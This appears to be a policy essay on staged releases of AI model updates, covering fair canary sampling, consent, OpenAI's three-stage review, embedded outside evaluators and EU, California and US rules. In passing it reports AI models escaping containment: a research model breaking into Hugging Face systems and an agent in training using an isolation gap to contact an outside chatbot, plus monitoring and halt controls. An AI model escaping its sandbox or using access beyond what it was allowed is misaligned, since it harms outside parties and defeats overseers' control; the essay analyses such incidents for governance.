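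Meyer's argument shows that if a company may give an update to everyone, it may normally try it on 1% first. The objectors could still be right, because the argument leaves open whether the company may give the update to everyone. If releasing a model that might mishandle suicidal users would be wrong, trying it on a random 1% of them would be wrong for the same reason, though it would put fewer people at risk.

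Who benefits also matters, because a canary release puts the risk on a few people and makes everyone else safer, whereas a full release exposes everyone. Choosing those few at random is a good answer to this concern, since each customer beforehand has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being among the first, and everyone gains from the test. Meyer (2019) goes further in slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, arguing that organisations that control policies for large groups often have an ethical duty to test them.

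### Choosing the first users fairly

The company has to draw a new random sample of users for each update. If its feature flags pick accounts by the same rule every time, the same 1% of users get every faulty update first. With 50 updates a year, they would be in all 50 canaries. With a new draw for each update, about 39% of users would be in at least one canary, and hardly anyone would be in more than three.

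Releasing updates to free users first, as Cloudflare does for one of its services, is harder to defend for a chatbot. It protects the customers who bring in the most money, and some of the people it exposes to risk can't afford to leave the free tier.

A company can also give people more say. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website for researchers who run trials in ordinary health care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking for their help in finding out. For a small change to a chatbot, a standing notice would be enough. The company could use it to tell users that it sometimes gives new versions to a random group, and to offer a setting that keeps them on the old version until the rollout is complete. If the company announced each test while it was running, users might look for faults or imagine improvements, so it is better to tell them afterwards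 which version they had.

A riskier change calls for express agreement. For example, a retrained personality that might make lonely people more dependent should go first to people who have chosen to try it. This is fairer than a random draw, but the volunteers will differ from other users. At the rates OpenAI has published, about 30 of 20,000 random users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week. If such people are a third as likely to volunteer, 20,000 volunteers would include about 10. The company can give the update to a random half of the volunteers and soundly compare the two halves, but the result applies only to people like them. Volunteers can therefore help the company find the worst faults before it draws a random group, but they can't replace that group.

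Companies should keep minors out of the early stages, since a child's click on "try the new version" is hardly informed consent. But if companies exclude minors from every stage, minors will get the update at full release with no evidence about how it affects them. Companies should first test the model with simulated teenage users and check how the update affected adults. They can then open a small, separate stage for teenagers whose parents have agreed, with trained reviewers reading the conversations.

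People in crisis are harder to exclude because the company doesn't know who they are. It could search old conversations for signs of distress, but that would mean labelling users by their mental health to run a product test. A less intrusive method is to check each conversation as it happens and switch it to the old version if the user seems to be in danger.

When a developer builds on another company's model, the people at risk from an update may have no relationship with the company that makes it. For example, if a pharmacy uses such a model to answer customers' questions, those customers didn't choose the supplier. Access to a version of the model that doesn't change lets the pharmacy test the new one on past questions before switching, but the supplier has to give it enough warning to do so. Users who agree to try a new personality and find it upsetting should also be able to return to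 the old one the same day.

### The company's own review

Most users will never read a notice, so in practice their protection depends on the people at the company who approve a launch. OpenAI described its current process in November 2026, after one of its research models escaped its restrictions in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a frontier model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next of three stages.

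| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Checks before it begins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Containment and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the environment, and keep trying during the research |
| Use by staff | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | The model's own training, misuse filters and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it, including replays of staff's coding sessions |
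| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's own training, misuse filters and investigations of suspicious accounts | More safety tests, automated attacks, a fresh look at alerts from the staff stage and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a launch needs. Executives can accept or reject the group's advice, and a safety committee of the board oversees their decisions.

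There is some evidence that this review can stop a launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI decided in September, on safety grounds, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, chair of the board's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

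Someone also has to be ready to act between reviews. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring software detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work wasn't stopped for two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to be willing to give that order.

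OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases as well. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to produce them. For the pharmacy's 40-word rule, the developer might argue that shorter answers will add no more than 5 dangerous ones per 100,000, using a replay of past questions as evidence. The developer would also have to state any assumptions, such as that customers will keep mentioning their other medicines unprompted. A reviewer could then see that nobody had checked this assumption, which a table of good test scores would not show.

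OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation. Its first guidelines cover only training runs, and the November review applies when a frontier model moves from one stage to the next. Editing the prompt of a model that is already public doesn't move the model to a new stage, so the published process doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the product team will look at the edit.

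### What outside evaluators can see

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now let outsiders examine their work from the inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

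A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on site within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The rules include a cooling-off period and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

METR's first reports under the Anthropic arrangement show that this access is more than a formality, since METR can use it to challenge the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

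Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR doesn't profit from a launch.

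These evaluators write assessments but cannot stop a release. They also concentrate on severe risks, so six people investigating whether AI is speeding up AI research are unlikely to notice that a chatbot has stopped asking users about other medicines.

### Pressure to launch and the cost of failure

A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer which holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants the leading developers to adopt common rules so that each loses less by being cautious.

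Public failures also harm the companies responsible. After the agent's escape in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Basu reports that Sam Altman also postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Defenders of company discretion can fairly argue that OpenAI already has strong reasons to be careful and knows far more about its systems than any regulator does.

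But a company bears only part of the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a week of extra testing would cost it $2 million in lost sales. The update has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, which the extra week would catch. If the fault were released, it would cost the company $10 million and its users $60 million.

| Who is counting | Expected loss from releasing now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
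| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company alone | 5% of $10 million = $0.5 million | $2 million | Release now |
| The company and its users | 5% of $70 million = $3.5 million | $2 million | Wait |

The figures are invented, and if users would also lose something by waiting, that loss belongs in the second row. Nobody in this example is reckless, but the company has made a decision that makes sense for its own finances and is wrong for everyone taken together.

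Faults also damage a company's reputation only if people notice them. The public saw Grok call itself "MechaHitler", but a chatbot that leaves out a warning about ibuprofen is unlikely to embarrass the company that made it. Fear of scandal therefore makes companies careful about obvious faults, which a short canary release would probably have caught anyway, and gives them little reason to spend money looking for less noticeable ones.

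### Which updates trigger a legal duty

Three sets of rules now apply to the release of advanced models in Europe and the United States, and all of them focus on very large harms.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of its most capable category of general-purpose models. A code of practice sets out how providers can meet these duties, including by reporting on each model's severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company would revise such a report if it had reasonable grounds to think that its case for considering the risks acceptable had been "materially undermined". This could happen if further training changed the model's capabilities, or if a new use or connection to other systems made it more dangerous. A serious incident can also be a reason to revise the report.

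OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model will come out in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The framework covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, so ordinary flattery probably wouldn't count.

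The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large retraining surely qualifies and a new greeting surely doesn't, but developers have to judge the cases in between.

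Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, a large developer must publish its own framework for dealing with catastrophic risk and comply with it. SB 53 doesn't require anyone's permission for a release. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

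The US executive order of 2 June 2026 is narrower and voluntary. President Trump signed it a few weeks after abruptly withdrawing an earlier version, when technology executives had already gathered for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). Under the procedure described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a model above their threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together.

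The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) also notes that public release does not depend on government approval. Developers may still find it difficult to refuse, as GPT-5.6's limited release at the government's request suggested later that month. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

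The table shows how these rules would probably apply if a large developer today made familiar kinds of update to a model that all three cover. Some answers are uncertain because words like "materially" and "substantially" are open to interpretation.

| Update | EU code: revise the risk report? | SB 53: publish a new report? | US order: offer it for review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A word limit in the system prompt | No | No | No |
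| A lower default for reasoning effort | No | No | No |
| A serving change that corrupts some answers | Only after a serious incident | No | No |
| A retrained personality that flatters users | Probably not | Unclear | No |
| A tool that lets an agent act on outside systems | Yes, if it materially raises a severe risk | Unclear | Only if it takes the model over the cyber threshold |
| Retraining that makes the model much better at hacking | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the developer chooses to take part |
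| A new flagship model | It needs its own report | Yes | Yes, if it is over the threshold and the developer chooses to take part |

Most of the faults that users complained about in 2025 and 2026 came from updates in the first four rows. Developers did not have to show outsiders the evidence for such updates before releasing them, and these rules would not change that.

### Is the gap justified?

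There are good reasons not to make companies seek approval for everyday updates. OpenAI made five changes to ChatGPT's models in 16 days in March 2026. At that rate, if each change had needed a 30-day review, nine or ten would have been waiting at any time, and one of them might have corrected a wrong medication dose. A regulator that approved system prompts would also influence how a chatbot discusses politics, including the government that appointed the regulator. Many people who distrust OpenAI would rather leave that power with a company whose products they can stop using.

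But the law is designed to prevent disasters, and its thresholds miss harm that is spread across many users, even when the total is very large. Suppose an update leads to a serious medication error for one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. That is 800 people, far more than the 50 in California's definition, but each would be hurt separately, at home, so it would be hard to call their injuries a single incident.

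Outsiders can supervise these updates without approving each one. The law could require a large developer to publish its rules for everyday updates, including which changes it releases in stages, what evidence it needs before each stage and who can stop a rollout. The developer would record which version each user had, and auditors would examine a random sample of updates afterwards. Because the audits would come after release, a correction could still go out within the hour. SB 53 already holds companies to their own written rules on catastrophic harms, and this requirement would do the same for ordinary harms. It also resembles the change plans that the FDA approves for medical devices. Its weakness is that a company could write undemanding rules, though publication would help a little because journalists and business customers could compare them.

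Advance approval is easier to justify when an update could seriously harm people who don't use the product. Users can at least read a notice, join an opt-in group or leave. The woman Grok accused of celebrating children's deaths had none of these choices, and neither did Hugging Face when OpenAI's model broke into its systems. A company and its customers can't consent on behalf of outsiders, so someone who answers to the wider public should be able to block the update. In the United States, the closest equivalent for the most capable hacking models is a review that the developer can decline.
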